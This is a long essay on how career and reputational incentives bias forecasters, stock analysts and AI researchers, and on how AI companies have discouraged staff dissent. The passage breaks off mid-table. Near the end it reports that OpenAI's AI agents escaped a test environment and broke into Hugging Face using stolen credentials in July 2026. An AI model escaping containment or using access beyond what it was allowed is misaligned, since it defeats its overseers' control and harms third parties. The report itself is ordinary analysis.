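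Laster, Bennett and Geoum's *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* models forecasters whose employers pay them partly for accuracy and partly for the publicity that comes with the best forecast. If only accuracy counts, everyone predicts the average outcome. If only publicity counts, forecasters spread out in proportion to the probabilities. Of ten forecasters, four would choose an outcome with a 40% probability and one would choose an outcome with a 10% probability, and each would then have a 10% chance of winning. They all have the same information and beliefs, but to an outsider they seem to disagree.

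Forecasters whose pay depends most on publicity should make the most unusual predictions. Laster and colleagues tested this on 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth from 129 firms, published between 1976 and 1995. Forecasts from industrial corporations, which use them mainly for planning, differed from the consensus by an average of 0.37 percentage points, while those from independent forecasters, who depend on publicity, differed by 0.82. Departing from the consensus didn't improve accuracy. Over the whole period, the consensus was more accurate than all but one of the 38 firms with long records. The evidence is indirect, because independent forecasters may also have used different methods or had worse information.

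Employer type explained about 10% of the variation in how far forecasters strayed from the consensus, but less than 1% of the variation in whether they were above or below it. This roughly matches the model, in which a low forecast becomes more attractive when too many people make high ones, so the average stays close to the truth even though many individual forecasts are biased. If AI researchers were competing only to be the one who predicted correctly, their average timeline might deserve more trust than any individual's.

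Ottaviani and Sørensen analysed a contest in which forecasters also have private evidence. Suppose the researcher's evidence points to 10 years, the public expects 20, and the two deserve equal weight. The honest forecast is then 15 years. (The model uses bell curves, which suit timelines only roughly.) A researcher who wants to look well informed to a trusting audience, and doesn't know their own ability, would say 17.5. In a large contest where everyone else is honest, the best strategy is to say 10, ignoring the consensus. Once everyone exaggerates, the field is more crowded away from the middle, and the researcher's forecast settles at about 13.8.

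A listener who knows the rules of the contest can work backwards from 13.8 years to the evidence behind it, so this kind of exaggeration needn't destroy any information. Herding is worse in this respect, because listeners can't recover the evidence when a researcher says only something as vague as "sooner than you think". But few members of the public will work backwards from 13.8 years, and those who take it at face value will be misled.

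Competition also distorts the probabilities that forecasters state. Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler concluded in a 2007 paper, as summarised by CXO Advisory, that forecasters trying to beat one another state extreme probabilities and behave as if they were overconfident. Suppose ten people all put the chance of a large AI-run cyberattack next year at 10%. If nine of them say so, the tenth can beat them nine times in ten by saying 5%, but only one time in ten by saying 15%, because the attack probably won't happen. When a disaster is unlikely, most competing forecasters would therefore understate the risk, and a few would exaggerate it in the hope of winning alone.

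Nobody can win a forecasting contest about human extinction, so another idea from Laster and colleagues is more relevant to that question. Under their "Rolodex hypothesis", forecasters get publicity for extreme views whether or not these prove correct, because journalists keep a list of reliable pessimists and optimists to call. Such forecasters would stay on the same side of the consensus year after year, whereas those trying to win a contest would have no reason to favour either side. An AI researcher known for predicting certain doom, or for scoffing at it, could build a career this way without any of their forecasts ever being tested.

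### When the audience judges motives

Some listeners care more about whose side a speaker is on than about whether the speaker is clever. The economist Glenn Loury argues in *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* (1994) that the people most loyal to a community's values are usually also the most anxious to keep its good opinion. If the community shuns anyone who says a certain thing, loyal members mostly avoid saying it. Anyone who does say it is therefore more likely to be disloyal, and listeners are right to infer this, even about a loyal speaker who has noticed something true.

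Loury expected people in this position to resort to euphemism and platitude. He also warned that a group could start on a disastrous course that many members thought was a mistake but none could criticise. In a recent essay, *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, he writes that someone who speaks unguardedly risks "not only being refuted but being classified".

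Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) turned the argument into a formal model and showed that a speaker needn't be vain or ambitious to care about her reputation. In the model, an adviser has exactly the same goals as the decision-maker, who suspects she may be biased in a particular direction. She cares about her reputation only because she wants him to listen next time.

Suppose a minister asks a researcher whether a new AI model is dangerous. The model is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and the researcher's evidence is right 75% of the time. The minister thinks there is an 80% chance that she is sincere and a 20% chance that she is a zealot who would call any model dangerous. Now imagine 1,000 such researchers examining a model that really is dangerous. Of the 800 sincere ones, 600 warn the minister, and so do all 200 zealots. When the danger is later confirmed, the minister should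 conclude that a researcher who warned him has a 75% chance of being sincere (600 out of 800), so her reputation falls from 80% to 75% even though she was right.

If a researcher warns about an AI model that turns out to be safe, the probability that she is sincere drops to 50%. If she calls the model safe, the probability rises to 100% even if she is wrong, because a zealot would never have said so. In the ability models, being proved right repairs the damage from dissent, but here it only limits the damage. A sincere researcher who cares enough about future decisions will therefore call the AI model safe whatever she found. If the minister understands this, he will ignore her reassurance too. Morris proved that the adviser conveys no information when future decisions matter enough compared with the present one.

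The suspicion also has benefits, because it restrains biased advisers, who may hide their bias to keep their influence, and helps decision-makers learn whom to trust. Morris found that the overall effect could be good or bad. Hard evidence removes much of the problem, because an adviser who can later prove what she saw has a reason to tell the truth. The problem also shrinks considerably if she values honesty whether or not anyone believes her.

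Unlike a forecaster who cares only about a career, Morris's adviser has a reason to warn of extinction, because she cares about the decision itself. If that decision could be the last, she has no future influence to protect by keeping quiet. The temptation to keep quiet is greatest for someone who thinks that today's systems are fairly safe but later ones may be deadly, because credibility will be more useful later. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic holds roughly that view, but he has spoken bluntly anyway.

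Whether speakers understate or overstate risk depends on which bias their audience suspects. A researcher talking to an official who dislikes "doomers" has reason to play down the danger. An audience of campaigners may suspect a lab employee of protecting the company, in which case an honest reassurance hurts the speaker's reputation and a warning helps it. Morris notes that if listeners suspect both kinds of bias, speakers can still tell the truth when there are only two possible messages, but with a wider range their messages cluster in the middle. A researcher asked for a probability of disaster in front of a mixed audience may find a moderate figure the safest answer.

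People rarely admit to holding back their views in public. The essay *The Sincerity Trap* quotes one such admission by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and the main author of America's AI Action Plan. In April 2026, after leaving government, Ball said on a podcast that he was now saying things he had believed for years but had kept to himself "for Straussian reasons", a reference to the idea that serious thinkers sometimes conceal their views from the public. His case shows that people who shape AI policy do sometimes conceal their views. It is weak evidence that they understate the danger of AI models, because much of what he then revealed was about the American government and the quality of Silicon Valley's elites.

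### Social pressure and shared denial

Timur Kuran's theory of preference falsification covers any opinion that powerful people dislike, whether or not it reflects on the speaker's ability. In a passage that *Quick Take* quotes, he argues that people sometimes oppose a popular policy because they value speaking their minds, even though they know they can't change the policy and will damage their reputation. Each person weighs that satisfaction against the penalty for speaking, and two people with the same beliefs and employer can make different choices.

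The penalty for voicing an unpopular view usually shrinks as more people voice it, which makes public opinion a poor guide to private opinion. Suppose ten researchers at a lab all think it is being reckless. The first will say so alone, the second will speak once one person has, the third once two have, and so on, until all ten have spoken. If the second researcher instead waits for two others, only the first ever speaks, and the lab appears to have only one critic. The same process works at a lab where everyone is expected to be worried and ten people privately think the fears are overblown.

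Everyone in Kuran's account knows what they believe, whereas people in Bénabou's model of groupthink can be in denial. In that model, one person's denial spreads to others when it harms them. Subordinates suffer more from a leader's mistakes than the leader does from theirs, so they have more reason to share the leader's illusions, and both realism and delusion tend to spread from the top down.

Even this model doesn't always lead to overconfidence about preventing a disaster. Bénabou applies it to groups that become fatalistic as well as to groups with an illusion of control. A lab with an illusion of control would overrate its ability to keep its systems safe. Staff at a fatalistic lab might accept that a dangerous race will continue whatever they do, and avoid evidence that they could slow it.

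### What the models predict for AI companies

The table applies each model to three people at a frontier company, assuming the public expects moderate risk and steady progress. "Capability" covers both how good AI is now and how fast it will improve. The economists did not write about AI companies, so these predictions extend their reasoning.

| Model | What triggers the bias | Company head | Senior researcher | Junior researcher |
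|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputational herding | Speakers are unsure of their ability, and others have already spoken | Mild pull towards the consensus on risk and capability | Mild pull towards the consensus on both | Strong pull towards the consensus on both |
| Prendergast and Stole | Speakers know their ability and speak repeatedly, and the truth stays hidden | Clings to old claims about both | Clings to old claims about both | Overreacts to the latest evidence on both |
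| Effinger and Polborn | A sole able expert earns far more than one of several | Contradicts rivals, mostly on capability, where a lone success attracts money | Contradicts colleagues on both if hoping to found a company | Little effect on either while labs hire many good researchers |
| Contests (Laster and colleagues; Ottaviani and Sørensen) | The closest forecast gets most of the credit | Exaggerates private evidence on capability; no effect on extinction risk | Same as the head, if seeking publicity | Same, and more strongly if a win would make their name |
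| Loury and Morris | The audience suspects a particular bias | Understates capability if suspected of hype; overstates risk if suspected of putting profit first | Understates risk and capability if suspected of alarmism | Same as a senior researcher, with more future influence to protect |
| Kuran | Powerful people punish an opinion | Says what investors and governments want to hear on both | Says what managers want to hear on both, unless integrity matters more | Says what the team wants to hear on both |
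| Bénabou (illusion of control) | Everyone suffers from the group's mistakes | Sincerely underrates risk and overrates the product | Shares the head's optimism on both | Shares it on both, having the least control over the outcome |

Reputation theory alone does not predict whether insiders will understate or exaggerate risks. Anyone who says they must be hiding their fears to protect their careers, or exaggerating to get attention, is assuming that the conditions in one row of the table hold. Determining which row applies takes evidence about what the speakers know, who is listening and whether the truth will come out.

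The most direct test is to compare past forecasts with what happened. In the timeline example, the researcher's evidence justified 15 years. If researchers in that position say 13.8, outcomes will on average be closer to the old consensus than they predicted. If they say 17.5, outcomes will on average be further from it. Ottaviani and Sørensen report that most studies of professional forecasters have found the first pattern, which is a sign of exaggeration, though some economists question its statistical significance. Researchers could run the same test on forecasts of AI capability, but not on forecasts of extinction. The test would also miss forecasters who hold back information by sending only coarse messages to an audience that understands them.

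Another test is whether people gain standing when their warnings prove correct. They should if audiences are judging ability, but if audiences are judging motives, they may lose standing even so, as the researcher did with the minister.

Comparing what the same person tells different audiences would also help. If investors expect rapid progress but suspect chief executives of hype, an executive who is herding will agree that progress will be rapid, while one who is afraid of looking like a salesman will sound more cautious than the investors do.

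Questioning people confidentially can't show whether they are in shared denial or are right, because they believe what they say in both cases. To find out, someone outside the group would have to examine the evidence its members may have been avoiding.

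## What happened to stock analysts who broke with the consensus?

Testing these theories requires many dated forecasts, along with records of what happened and of the forecasters' later careers. Economists have studied stock analysts closely because all of this data exists for them. A typical analyst works for a brokerage house, follows a few companies, and publishes forecasts of their earnings per share along with advice to buy, hold or sell. Commercial databases store each forecast under the analyst's name. The company reports its earnings within a year or so, and an analyst who changes jobs reappears in the database under a new employer.

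In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) followed 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. The average analyst covered about nine companies a year, and about 14% of analysts changed employer each year. Their employers had reasons to want both optimism and accuracy. A brokerage house earns commissions when its clients trade, and the larger ones also earn fees from underwriting, which means selling a company's new shares to investors. Optimistic forecasts help both businesses, but clients stop listening to analysts who are often wrong.

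### Inexperienced analysts and bold forecasts

Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, examined whether analysts lost their jobs over bold forecasts, meaning ones that departed from the consensus. Their data covered 8,421 analysts and 4,527 companies from 1983 to 1996, according to Bikhchandani and Sharma's survey *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts, and also over bold forecasts, even when accuracy was equal. They also stayed closer to the consensus than experienced analysts did, as though they knew of this risk.

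They were also slower to publish. In the example of Ann and Bob, Ann speaks first, so she has no one else's opinion to follow. A nervous analyst can avoid being in Ann's position by waiting for others to publish.

Bikhchandani and Sharma report some evidence that a young analyst who departs from the consensus is penalized for being wrong but gains little from being right. This is close to Bob's situation when able forecasters share their evidence, since he had much more to lose by being wrong alone than to gain by being right alone. Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison found a similar pattern among mutual fund managers between 1992 and 1995.

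Inexperienced analysts' tendency to stay near the consensus is weak evidence on its own that they were hiding their views. Someone who knows little about a company ought to give other people's forecasts a lot of weight. The job losses are stronger evidence, because employers treated the same behaviour differently depending on who did it. But a database shows only that an analyst stopped publishing, so some may have left for better work.

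### The reward for optimism

Hong and Kubik avoided this problem by studying analysts who stayed in the profession and moved between brokerage houses. Each year they used a ranking by the magazine *Institutional Investor* to identify ten high-status houses. They counted moves into that group as promotions and moves out of it as demotions. Analysts at the top houses could earn more than $15 million a year.

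The accuracy score ranked each analyst against the others who covered the same company, so that analysts weren't penalized for following companies that were hard to predict. The optimism score was the share of an analyst's forecasts that were higher than the average of the other analysts' forecasts. Both scores were averaged over three years. The table shows, in percentage points, how much an extreme score changed an analyst's yearly chance of a move compared with other analysts.

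| Analyst's record | Demotion (average chance 7.8%) | Promotion (average chance 2.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate tenth | +4.8 | −1.4 |
| Most accurate tenth | −2.5 (not significant) | +1.1 |
| Most optimistic tenth | −3.2 | +2.5 |
| Least optimistic tenth | +0.4 (not significant) | −0.3 (not significant) |

Among analysts of similar accuracy, the most optimistic tenth were nearly twice as likely as the rest to be promoted. An analyst had to forecast above the average only about 65% of the time to be in that group. The least optimistic tenth suffered no clear penalty, although the estimates are too rough to rule one out. At the average rates, the whole sample would contain only about 145 demotions and 170 promotions.

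Brokerage houses therefore cared about accuracy, contrary to what some critics alleged, but they also rewarded optimism. Hong and Kubik retell a case from the financial press. Jonathan Cohen of Merrill Lynch used valuation models and would not go along with the numbers that technology companies gave him. After he left, Merrill hired Henry Blodget, who was more willing to accept them, and later assigned him to cover Microsoft even after the internet shares he had championed collapsed.

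Accuracy mattered less when the analyst's own brokerage had underwritten the shares. Being in the least accurate tenth raised the chance of demotion by about six percentage points for an analyst who covered no companies underwritten by her brokerage, but by only about four if such companies made up 5% of those she covered. Extreme optimism lowered the chance of demotion by 1.7 points in the first case and by nearly five in the second. Both differences are only marginally significant.

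The stock boom of the late 1990s had a similar effect. Being among the least accurate analysts raised the chance of demotion by 8.1 percentage points between 1986 and 1995, but by only 4.6 points from 1996 to 2000. Optimism reduced the chance of demotion by about two points in the earlier period and about four in the later one. This second change is less certain than the first, because chance alone would produce a change of that size about one time in seven.

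Reputational herding can't explain why optimism helped analysts' careers, because Ann and Bob's audience judges only their ability and doesn't care whether they say "high" or "low". Together with the job losses among inexperienced analysts, the results suggest that the direction of dissent matters. Departing from the consensus was risky for a beginner, but forecasting slightly above it helped an analyst's career because people at the brokerage house were trying to sell shares.

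Not every analyst is optimistic, and Hong and Kubik suggest that this is partly because some have a conscience. It also takes skill to write an optimistic report that clients will believe, because the forecast needs a business model and projections to support it.

Some analysts may also flatter companies they would like to work for. In *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts*, Joanne Horton, George Serafeim and Shan Wu studied analysts who cover banks and might later work for one. For banks that could hire them, these analysts made relatively optimistic forecasts early in the year and relatively pessimistic ones later, which makes it easier for a bank to beat expectations when it reports its results. They didn't do this for companies that were unlikely to hire them. Because the study compared forecasts by the same analysts, a cheerful temperament can't explain the difference.

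### What higher standing does

If analysts stay near the consensus because they fear for their reputations, they should do so less once their reputations improve. Liyue Yan tested this in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* (*Strategy Science*, December 2025) by comparing analysts who won an award with runners-up of similar ability. The study compared how much each group's behaviour changed after the award, which removes effects common to both groups. Yan's earlier dissertation, *Consequences of Winning*, reports that analysts herded less after their reputations rose. It also reports that winners were 30% to 40% more likely than similar analysts to start a business, so an award seems to make people more willing to take several kinds of risk.

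But bolder forecasts are not necessarily more candid. *How does reputational capital affect professional behavior?* (Jung, Lu and Wu, 2019) compares analysts who came third and fourth in *Institutional Investor*'s annual poll, in which fund managers vote for the best analysts in each industry. The top three become "all-stars". Scores usually run from 0 to 40, and third and fourth place are on average only 1.6 points apart, so which of the two analysts becomes a star is largely luck. Between 2001 and 2014, the pairs' forecasts were similar in the year before the vote. Afterwards, the new stars published more often and made bolder forecasts. Their forecasts were also more optimistic, by about 17 cents a share among the closest pairs, and less accurate, by about 11 cents.

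Jung and colleagues think the winners were using their new influence to bring in trading commissions. Overconfidence after winning could produce similar forecasts. *Do Professional Rankings Affect Analyst Behavior?* makes the same comparison and also found that the winners were more optimistic. They had better careers too, and were given higher priority when they asked questions on companies' earnings calls. The paper concludes that success makes finance professionals "more, rather than less, strategic".

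A strong reputation also protects analysts who make mistakes. In Hong and Kubik's data, being in the least accurate tenth raised an ordinary analyst's chance of demotion by 5.2 percentage points, but a star's by only 1.6. Stars also have other offers. In an interview quoted by Jung and colleagues, one analyst said that a high ranking gives "significant leverage within your own firm". Jung and colleagues also cite research showing that companies are less likely to shut stars out of earnings calls, even stars who have rated them negatively.

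Some contrary evidence comes from John Graham's study of 5,293 recommendations made by 237 investment newsletters between 1980 and 1992. He treated the Value Line survey as the market leader. Bikhchandani and Sharma report that newsletters with high reputations were more likely to follow Value Line, perhaps because they had more to lose. Graham found that ability mattered most, and that less able newsletters herded more. A good reputation may therefore make a forecaster more cautious unless the forecaster also has confidence in the evidence or some protection against being fired.

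Falling behind can also make analysts bolder, because an analyst who expects to finish near the bottom anyway has less to fear from one more mistake. In *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, Yin and Zhang found in data from 1991 to 2007 that analysts who had fallen behind partway through the year were more likely than the leaders to make bolder forecasts later in the year. The tendency was stronger among inexperienced analysts, even though they are generally expected to be more timid.

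### Were the bold analysts right?

In *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, Clement and Tse (2005) found that analysts who made bold earnings forecasts were, on average, more accurate than those who stayed with the herd. Bold forecasts also contained more of the analyst's private information. They came more often from analysts with experience, a good record and a large employer, and less often from analysts who followed many industries. When analysts revised a forecast by herding, the size and direction of the revision helped to predict the error in the new forecast, which suggests that they had left out something they knew.

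This is compatible with the finding that new stars become bolder and less accurate if well-informed people have more reason to disagree with everyone else, which may be the case. Bold forecasts would then be better on average, but a person pushed to be bolder without new evidence would make worse forecasts. The economic forecasters studied by Laster and colleagues departed from the consensus to get publicity, and did not become more accurate by doing so. To judge a bold forecast, a listener needs to know whether the speaker has new evidence or has only become freer to speak.

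Investors seem to assume that analysts who break with the consensus know something others don't. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, studied some 5,714 companies from 1993 to 2005 and found that share prices react more strongly when an analyst's new recommendation moves away from the consensus than when it moves towards it. They interpret this as evidence that analysts herd and that the market allows for it. Jegadeesh argues that investors' awareness of herding usually limits the harm, according to Emory Business' *Analysts might herd but don't trample investors* (2011). Part of the result may have a simpler explanation, since even a sincere recommendation may contain no news if it only catches up with what others have already said.

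### Herding or shared information?

Analysts who all cut their forecasts after a profit warning may have reacted to it separately, which Bikhchandani and Sharma call "spurious" herding. They criticize many studies for failing to separate this from real herding. One laborious way to do so would be to list and measure all the public facts that analysts might have been responding to.

Honest analysts also learn from one another. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* points out that analysts forecast in sequence, so the later ones can see the earlier forecasts. If the consensus for a company is $2.00 a share and an analyst publishes $2.10, readers can't tell from her forecast alone whether she held back. She may have weak contrary evidence that, weighed with the consensus, justifies $2.10. Or she may have strong evidence that justifies $2.20 and have suppressed half of the difference.

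Ivo Welch partly got round this by studying about 50,000 recommendations that 226 brokers issued between 1989 and 1994. If analysts follow others because the others know something, they should follow more closely when the others turn out to be right. Bikhchandani and Sharma explain that the two most recent revisions by other analysts did have more influence when they proved to be good predictors. But analysts moved towards the overall consensus just as much when it was wrong, which looks less like learning. The consensus also influenced analysts much more in rising markets, so people's public views may reflect unusually little of what they privately know during a boom.

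*Do Financial Analysts Herd?* tests for herding using mergers between brokerage houses, which reduce the number of people forecasting a company's earnings for reasons that may have nothing to do with the company. In the paper's theory, having fewer forecasters makes the forecasts spread out if forecasters want to stay close to one another, and draw together if they want to stand apart. The mergers provided strong evidence that analysts have an incentive to herd.

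### Analysts who overshoot

A third kind of test gives the opposite answer. If the analyst who publishes $2.10 is being honest, actual earnings should come in above that figure about as often as below it. If she believes $2.20, they will come in above $2.10 more than half the time. If she believes $2.05 and is trying to stand out, they will more often come in below it. Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann set out this logic for exchange-rate forecasts. A forecast overshoots if it is above the consensus and the outcome is lower than the forecast, or if it is below the consensus and the outcome is higher. An overshooting rate under 50% means herding, and one over 50% means anti-herding.

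Shared information doesn't spoil the test if the researcher gives equal weight to forecasts above and below the consensus. A bad year for a whole industry makes high forecasts more likely to be too high and low forecasts less likely to be too low, and the two effects roughly cancel. The same is true of a general habit of optimism.

Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati published a test of this kind in 2006 and found no support for herding in analysts' earnings forecasts. Instead, analysts overshot the consensus in the direction of their private information, by an economically large amount. *Do German security analysts herd?* found the same in Germany between 1994 and 2005, where about 60% of forecasts overshot. If an analyst's uncertainty about a company's earnings follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 cents, an overshooting rate of 60% means publishing a forecast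 about 5 cents further from the consensus than the analyst's real belief.

Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, likewise found that analysts give their private information more weight than it deserves, especially when it is more favourable than the consensus. Analysts therefore exaggerate most in the optimistic direction, which is the one employers rewarded in Hong and Kubik's data. Owen Lamont's disputed 2002 finding about older economic forecasters also supports this side of the argument.

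Not everyone thinks overshooting is a strategy. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2017) found that individual economic forecasters typically overreact to news, and explained this as a sincere error in how people form beliefs. Bernhardt and his co-authors argued that overconfidence could not explain their own results, partly because the bias shrank when analysts had more information. The two studies looked at different kinds of forecast, so both explanations may be right.

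Bordalo and colleagues also found that the consensus forecast underreacts to news even though individual forecasters overreact. This can happen when each forecaster sees only part of the news. Suppose ten forecasters each have one piece of evidence pointing the same way. Even if each overreacts to their own piece, the average forecast can move less than it would if all ten had seen all the evidence. So a slow-changing consensus doesn't prove that forecasters are holding back their views.

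Much of the conflict between the studies arises because they measure different things. Hong, Kubik and Solomon compared inexperienced analysts with experienced ones, while the overshooting tests compare forecasts with outcomes. Both results will hold if experienced analysts exaggerate a lot and inexperienced ones exaggerate a little. In that case, inexperienced analysts' forecasts may be closer to their real beliefs than experienced analysts' forecasts are to theirs.

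Whether analysts herd may also depend on the kind of statement they make. Jegadeesh and Kim, like Welch, studied recommendations, which usually come in five grades from "strong buy" to "strong sell", and their results point to herding. The overshooting tests use earnings forecasts, which can be any number. A coarse scale makes conformity easier, as it does in cascades, because an analyst who is only slightly gloomier than everyone else may not lower a recommendation by a whole grade.

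The evidence suggests that career pressure discourages new analysts from breaking with the consensus and that commercial pressure pushes forecasts upwards. Analysts with established reputations depart from the consensus more freely, though doing so doesn't always make them more accurate. These findings don't justify the broader claim that analysts as a profession are timid and hide their disagreements.

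### From analysts to AI researchers

The reward for optimism probably carries over to AI companies. The closest parallel is an analyst whose brokerage had underwritten the shares being rated, because a researcher who comments on the safety of an employer's model is also judging something the employer sells. The average analyst had such a tie to only about 3% of the companies they covered, whereas nearly everything that staff at a frontier AI company know first-hand concerns their employer's own products. Extending Hong and Kubik's estimates that far would be rash, but nothing in them suggests that the pressure would be weaker.

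Optimism is harder to define for AI researchers than for stock analysts. An optimistic analyst forecasts higher earnings, but an AI researcher can be optimistic about progress and gloomy about safety, and even a warning can be good publicity for the product. The record of analysts is therefore clearer evidence of a bias towards overstating progress than of one towards understating danger.

AI researchers also have future employers to think about, including rival labs. If bank analysts bias their forecasts in favor of banks that might hire them, researchers at one lab may well hold back criticism of its rivals. One could test this with Horton and her colleagues' method, by comparing what the same researchers say about companies that might employ them and companies that wouldn't.

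Seniority should also protect AI researchers as it protects analysts. A well-known researcher with offers from other labs resembles a star analyst, who can survive mistakes that would end a beginner's career. Outside researchers who depend on a company for early access to its models are in roughly the position of an analyst who wants to ask a question on an earnings call. But outspoken senior people aren't necessarily the most reliable guides, since winning an award made analysts both more willing to break with the consensus and less accurate. Evan Hubinger's standing at Anthropic may help him speak bluntly, but we can't infer from it that his estimate of the chance of disaster is right.

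Analysts also make far more forecasts than AI researchers do, enough for an employer or an economist to separate skill from luck. Hong and Kubik averaged three years of forecasts to get usable scores, and even then most analysts scored between 41 and 61 out of 100 for accuracy. By ordinary statistical standards, it would take nearly 200 independent forecasts to have a good chance of telling a forecaster who overshoots 60% of the time from an honest one who overshoots 50% of the time. Few AI researchers will make that many dated public predictions in a career. Pooling many researchers' predictions wouldn't help much if they all depended on the same few models.

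Feedback is also slower for AI researchers than for stock analysts. An analyst who is wrong about this year's earnings finds out within months, which must limit how far anyone can drift from the evidence. Someone making claims about an AI catastrophe is in the same position as Bob when the truth never comes out, so herding on those questions could be worse among AI researchers than anything in the analysts' record.

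Stock analysts and AI researchers also break with different people. An analyst who makes a bold forecast contradicts other analysts, usually about a company that doesn't employ her, and her brokerage house pays her to publish forecasts. An AI researcher who voices a doubt in public may be contradicting the employer about its own product, and speaking in public may not be part of the job. Brokerage houses punished inexperienced analysts for bold forecasts even though they had hired them to forecast, so it is plausible that AI companies would punish dissent, but the evidence from analysts doesn't show how often they do or how severely.

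An analyst's forecast usually has little effect on what a company earns, but people who build AI can change what they are predicting. A lab head's forecast that a model will reach some level of ability next year is partly a plan, and the company can spend money to make it come true. But if a researcher warns that a model is dangerous, and the company delays its release and fixes the fault, no disaster follows, and anyone who scores the warning like an analyst's forecast will count it as a mistake.

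## What does dissent cost people who work at AI companies?

No database tracks AI researchers who contradict their employers, though one does for stock analysts. The evidence is a few cases that became public, mostly because the people involved decided to talk. Companies have made critics' shares conditional on their silence, held back research papers and dismissed staff. Chief executives have no manager to fear, but in autumn 2026 they faced a senator's rebuke and a lawsuit over their public statements.

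### Exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which forbade them from ever criticising the company. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose equity that had already vested. This gave former employees a financial reason to keep quiet for the rest of their lives, whereas an ordinary vesting schedule gives employees one only until their shares vest.

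Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Few people are likely to give up that much to be free to criticise a former employer.

Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision and that he was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that set out the power to take equity back. Chief executives sign many papers they haven't studied, so the signature doesn't settle what he knew. In two cases Piper examined, the departing employee had seven days to sign the exit agreement. Within a week of her first article, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel any vested equity, and it released them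 from the non-disparagement clause unless the company had also promised not to disparage them.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses, though it said it had never tied them to vested equity. Responding to an accusation on an online forum in July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had routinely put them in severance agreements, had started removing them and would not enforce the old ones against people with safety concerns. Meta enforced one in March 2025, when it persuaded an arbitrator to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her critical memoir of the company. Her book was not about AI risk, but anyone at Meta with a similar clause in a severance agreement could see that the company might enforce it against them.

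The exit agreements are the best documented of these deterrents, because the documents exist and OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted using such agreements. They restricted more than confidential information, such as details of an unreleased model, because a non-disparagement clause can also stop someone from saying that the company is reckless.

### Control over publication

Researchers build a reputation with future employers partly through their papers, so a company can harm their careers by blocking a paper, without dismissing anyone. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics". Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or politics. A senior manager told researchers studying recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive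 tone" in their paper.

That report followed the departure of Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team. Managors had told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google staff from it. She replied with conditions for complying and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google didn't meet them. Google says it accepted her resignation, and Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored too much relevant work. Two months later Google fired her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, and accused her of moving confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

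At Google, Satrajit Chatterjee and several colleagues wrote a paper challenging the company's published claim that its AI could design parts of computer chips better than people could. Google declined to publish the paper, saying it didn't meet the company's standards, and dismissed Chatterjee in March 2022. The company said it had cause, but Chatterjee sued for wrongful dismissal.

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules and could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Some of them said the company had become reluctant to publish results that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors'. One said the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a rival. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers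 on security flaws.

Wired reported in December 2025 that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left amid complaints that the company was hesitant to publish bad news about AI's effect on the economy. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was caught between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should discuss hard subjects but, because it builds AI, was also expected to offer solutions.

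Companies have legitimate reasons to review papers, since a rival can copy a published method and some papers are poor. An outsider who hears only that a company stopped a paper can't tell which reason applied. But selective review misleads readers even when every published paper is honest. Suppose a lab completes ten studies that make its models look good and ten that don't, and publishes all of the first group and half of the second. Two-thirds of the published studies will make the models look good, though only half of the completed studies did. Surveying the authors about their own papers wouldn't reveal this bias, because none of them understated anything.

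### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They used stolen credentials, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI let researchers from two outside non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack. METR, which assesses whether people could lose control of AI systems, published a detailed report in late August.

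About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and was trying to get several companies to agree to keep their models monitorable. This largely means that people can read a model's written reasoning and spot bad intentions in it. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, and OpenAI answered the next day.

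Some facts are undisputed. All three researchers worked on safety, and OpenAI dismissed them together, citing their handling of sensitive information. Korbak and Balesni both had extensive contact with outside organisations, and Wang says she opened a sensitive email meant for an executive. Both sides also say they want outside evaluators inside the company and models that people can monitor. OpenAI praised the researchers for "their willingness to speak up and challenge ideas", as quoted in AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026).

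They disagree about almost everything else.

| Question | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Did they break the rules? | Yes, each of them more than once | No, they kept to their jobs and to the norms of the time |
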